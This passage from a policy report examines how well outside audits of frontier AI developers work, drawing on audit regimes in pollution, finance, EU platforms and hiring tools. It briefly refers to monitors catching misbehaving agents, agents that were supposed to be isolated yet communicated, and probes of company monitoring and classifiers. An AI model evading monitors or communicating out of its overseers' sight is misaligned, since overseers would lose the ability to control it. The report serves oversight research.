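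The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own frameworks. They then applied fixed criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met.

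For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86 per cent. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

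The study counts a flaw as having no documented response if the company fixes it quietly, or announces the fix without saying who found the problem, so these figures don't show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the warnings. Companies sometimes have good reason to say little, because describing a repair in detail can help attackers find similar flaws. The study also covers only published findings, so it can't show how companies handle problems that assessors report privately.

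When a company doesn't disclose how it responded to a finding, outside readers can't tell whether it fixed the problem. OpenAI's response to the gpt-oss review is a better model because the company listed the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. To check repairs to a governance configuration, an assessor would need the right to return after a change. The assessor could then repeat the original attack and check that the repair was running on every product that needed it.

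### Which parts of a configuration outsiders have examined

Most of this work has focused on the model or the safeguards closest to it. The table compares the published work with the three layers of a governance configuration.

| Layer | What outsiders have examined | What their published work leaves largely unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime settings | How well classifiers resist attacks; how well monitors catch misbehaving agents; how supposedly isolated agents communicated | Whether each safeguard runs on every product and route; routing and tool permissions across a company |
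| Operating controls | Weaknesses in parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring | Who can change a threshold; whether the right people approved past changes; how quickly staff reviewed flagged cases over a whole period |
| Decision rules | The reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, including whether its models had reached a warning threshold | Release approvals, exceptions and overruled objections |

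The embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps. METR's access at Anthropic may already be broad enough to include change records, and Accenture's work there could extend to deployment decisions. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will see records of changes to training and of the behavior that monitors flagged. This access has not yet filled those gaps, and none of the four OpenAI pilots focuses mainly on the company's release approvals or its control over safety settings.

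Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, a gap that assessors with narrow assignments can miss. During that time, government institutes tested the classifiers by attacking them, METR reviewed two of the company's reports on sabotage, and a METR employee spent three weeks probing its internal monitoring. None of them had set out to list every way to access the models and check that the classifiers were on.

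## How well do audits work when the audited company pays?

An AI company usually chooses its auditor, agrees on the scope with the firm, pays its bill and decides a year later whether to hire it again. An auditor who correctly reports that the company's pathogen classifier never ran on one of its platforms may lose the client. The Illinois act bans fees that depend on an audit's results, but a developer can still pay the agreed fee and hire a more lenient auditor for the next audit.

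An auditor can keep the client happy without lying. She can leave a platform that might embarrass the company out of the scope, accept the company's definition of a vague word, or describe 90 late reviews as isolated cases. None of this would look like fraud to an outsider, and she may not notice that she is doing it.

Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides how much Transluce's staff may see and has some say over what they publish. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if she hopes to be invited back.

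Auditors have some reason to protect their reputations, since readers will eventually discount the opinions of a firm known for leniency. But the audited company hires the auditor, and a company with something to hide will be attracted to a firm with that reputation.

### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions on three visits a year and reported to the regulator.

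The regulator certified the auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have these audits in two regions. Researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

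| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors were told of | Unannounced checks on a random fifth of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the checks |

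Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, they also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5 per cent under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the new scheme.

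About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator treated them most severely. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a reading was above ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behavior where a bad report was likely to lead to severe penalties. The White House accord has no announced means of enforcement, so honest audits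 under it may not change companies' behavior.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

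The incentives apply fairly directly to AI audits, but the repeat measurements apply only in part. Anyone with the right instrument can sample the same chimney again, and a second AI auditor can export the settings again, send her own test message down each route to the model, and recount the late reviews. But she cannot measure whether catching 95 per cent of harmful requests is enough, or whether the test set resembles what a capable attacker would try, and two honest auditors could disagree about both. Even if repeat checks made it risky to misreport facts, an auditor who wanted to please her client could still be generous in her judgments, since nobody could prove those wrong.

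### What inspectors find in financial audits

US-listed companies also hire and pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. It visits the largest firms every year and publishes a report on each. The most quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. By the same standard, an AI auditor who gave a clean opinion without checking the contractors' platform would have done a deficient audit, even if the classifier had been running there all along.

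The latest reports, from August 2026, cover 2025 inspections. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 5 per cent for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY), 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. Their combined rate was 8 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. The rates were far higher at the next two firms, Grant Thornton (33 per cent) and BDO (34 per cent). Inspectors also found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

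CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement. It gives odds of about 1 in 14,000 that the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 per cent happened by chance. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. The post suggests that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

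The PCAOB had been under pressure. The SEC had replaced all but one of its board members. After an attempt to abolish the board failed, its budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its penalties halved.

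This evidence is circumstantial, and the post acknowledges "piling one speculation on top of another" about a confidential process, but it argues that a sudden improvement at four firms at once is even less plausible. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding faults, though such rates would also be expected if only the most powerful firms could get findings removed. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, credits the firms with real progress and adds that inspection findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

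These figures show that audit firms sometimes sign without enough evidence even when they know an inspector may read the file. They don't isolate the effect of who pays, because there is no comparison group of listed companies whose auditors were hired by someone else.

This inspection model is appealing for AI because the inspector checks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the signed report, and doesn't have to decide whether a classifier is safe. That avoids much of the difficulty of judging adequacy. But the PCAOB's inspectors work from detailed standards on what counts as enough evidence, and frontier AI auditing has no equivalent yet.

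### Platform audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which appeared in late 2024.

These auditors did report failures. KPMG counts 18 of the 19 platforms as having received a "negative" report overall, a category that includes qualified opinions. Opinions on individual obligations were mostly positive. KPMG (2026) later found that the positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first and second rounds, while the negative share fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Platforms may have fixed some of their problems, but they had also had a year to learn what their auditors would accept.

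The auditors were most cautious about the most important obligations, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, and seldom checked whether the assessment was right.

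*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how EY handled vague legal wording in its audit of Facebook. EY used the text of the law as its criteria and, where Meta had defined a term, added "management's definition". For example, Facebook had decided that handling a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere.

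Auditors also gave no conclusion on some provisions that the European Commission was already investigating. EY did this for 14 provisions at Facebook, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the big audit firms had recommended this approach in many such cases. Holznagel sees no legal basis for it. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

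Unlike the other auditors, FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave conclusions despite an open investigation. It was also the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on its systemic-risk obligations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 companies, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

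X was free to change auditors, and some other EU rules even require companies to do so periodically. One case can't establish X's motive. But whatever X intended, other auditors can draw the lesson that the one firm to criticise a client's risk management lost the work.

Solarova and Pecher (2026) point out that little is known about how well these audits ensure compliance. The audits also lack a comparison group, and auditors cautious about liability might have left the same gaps if the Commission had been paying them. Still, vague duties are a problem for AI audits too. An auditor under the Illinois act could accept a developer's definition of "appropriate classifiers", just as EY accepted Facebook's 72 hours. She might also withhold a conclusion because the state's attorney general had opened an investigation. Her task is easier in one respect, because she can measure what share of a named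 set of requests a classifier catches, while nobody has an agreed measure of damage to civic debate.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex and race, and post a summary online. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

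For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the study calls "null compliance". This discretion may also explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

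In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If all those applicants had belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28 per cent could have been. Some auditors used invented data instead of real applications, including scores from a random-number generator, which provide no information about the tool. One auditor graded tools as having "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

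The city did little to catch any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies. The city's enforcement agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

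The freedom to decide whether the law applies is most relevant to AI developers, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that wrongly leaves a model out under the Illinois act from one that never had to include it. But Illinois officials have only a handful of large developers to watch, far fewer than New York City has employers, so they could ask every developer to justify its list of models.

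### Taking the choice and the money away from the company

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. If plants pay into a common fund but still pick their auditors, they can choose lenient ones. If someone else assigns the auditors but the plants negotiate the fee, the fee can fall below the cost of doing the work. Without repeat checks, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money and do no more work than before.

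A purely random draw would suit AI badly because it might send network security specialists to judge a pathogen classifier. A public body could instead draw from a short list of firms that have the right skills and no ties to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's systems are surely as hard to learn. If the company couldn't end the assignment early or extend it, the auditor would have no reason to worry about dismissal or renewal. Under that rule, X could not have replaced FTI after one critical report.

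The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the US, already runs on pooled fees. Its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so no single company can punish it by withholding payment. But Canadian Accountant reports that the levy recently fell by 18.4 per cent, to $306 million, which shows that pooling shifts the dependence to whoever controls the pool. If AI developers ran an audit fund through a trade association, the auditors would still be working for the developers collectively.

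Someone would also have to set the fees. A flat rate was workable in Gujarat because most of the plants made textiles and needed similar measurements. AI companies differ much more, and an auditor who is paid too little for a job will be tempted to do less work than it requires.

Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to urgently explore new payment models. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for the least demanding auditor.

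### Cooling-off periods and registers

Brundage and colleagues would also impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditing and AI development. An auditor would have to wait before taking a job at a developer, so that she isn't tempted to go easy on a future employer. A developer's former engineer would have to wait before auditing, so that she doesn't judge her own work. People who inspect auditors need such rules too. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB stepped aside from the reports on their old firms.

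The same few hundred people in AI tend to move between developers, nonprofits and government institutes, so a long ban on all such moves would leave few people qualified to audit. A narrower rule could bar auditors only from auditing a former employer, or from joining a company they have just audited, but neither rule would address friendships between auditors and the people they audit.

California is setting up a register of AI auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties, so that a reader could tell an expert in biological risks from an expert in data centers. The Gujarat trial gives reason to doubt that registration alone will achieve much. Every auditor in the trial held the regulator's certificate, and the rules already limited how long a firm could keep a client, yet auditors still reported nearly three in ten readings falsely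 under the old system. A regulator can remove auditors from a register, but it first has to find out which ones deserve removal.

### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that would be responsible for finding out how well audits work when the audited company pays. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government.

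Its inspectors could read an auditor's files, as the PCAOB does, and repeat her factual tests, as the engineering colleges did. Rechecking one item in five deterred auditors in Gujarat because each filed so many readings. If an auditor falsified ten, the chance that at least one would be rechecked was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. At the same rate, an auditor of AI companies who completes one big audit a year would face only a 20 per cent chance of inspection each year, and a 67 per cent chance of at least one inspection over five years. Because there are so few frontier developers, inspectors could examine every audit instead.

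Inspectors could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an agent secretly changes something and watches whether the agent reports it. In an AI audit, an inspector could switch off the classifier on one route of an isolated copy of the system, or add an unapproved threshold change to the copy's change history. The inspector would then know the right answer, which is usually unknown in real audits. This would test whether the auditor notices the kinds of faults the inspector has thought of, but not whether the auditor is a good judge of what is safe enough.

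Inspectors can also miss problems. New York City's inspectors found one where the comptroller found 17. Publishing inspection reports offers some protection. US law requires the PCAOB to publish its reports, and without them no outsider could have noticed or questioned the sudden improvement at the Big Four.

A government could also do the auditing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical testing of AI models, especially in tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, which would include much of the work on settings and approvals. The study describes how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division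 produces better audits.

### Cost, scarce experts and delay

Duflo and colleagues estimated that these measures cost about $1,300 extra per plant in Gujarat and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call the figures far from definitive. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI, because nobody knows how many disasters an honest audit prevents. The cost would still be small for a large developer, even if independent assignment and inspection doubled the price of an audit. Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

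A more serious objection is that qualified auditors are scarce. Few people can judge a frontier model's safeguards, and every rule about independence disqualifies some of them. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. Brundage and colleagues reply that firms can form consortia or subcontract, so that no single auditor has to know everything. Better terms may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use, but they were already certified and knew how to sample chimney emissions, whereas training an expert in biological misuse takes years.

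Assignment could also delay releases. Stein and colleagues note that public tendering is less flexible than a private market, and a developer won't want to hold back a release while officials choose an auditor. Appointing each auditor in advance for a term of several years would avoid most of that wait, because the auditor would already know the company when a new model was ready.

Inspections of the auditors may come too late to check AI audits. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections in August 2026. That delay is tolerable for financial audits because an inspector can still read the files a year later. But by then an AI company may have replaced the model, the classifier and the threshold, so nobody could repeat the auditor's live tests. Inspectors of AI audits would have to work closer to the ten-day pace used in Gujarat, or require the company to keep a working copy of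 the system that the auditor tested.
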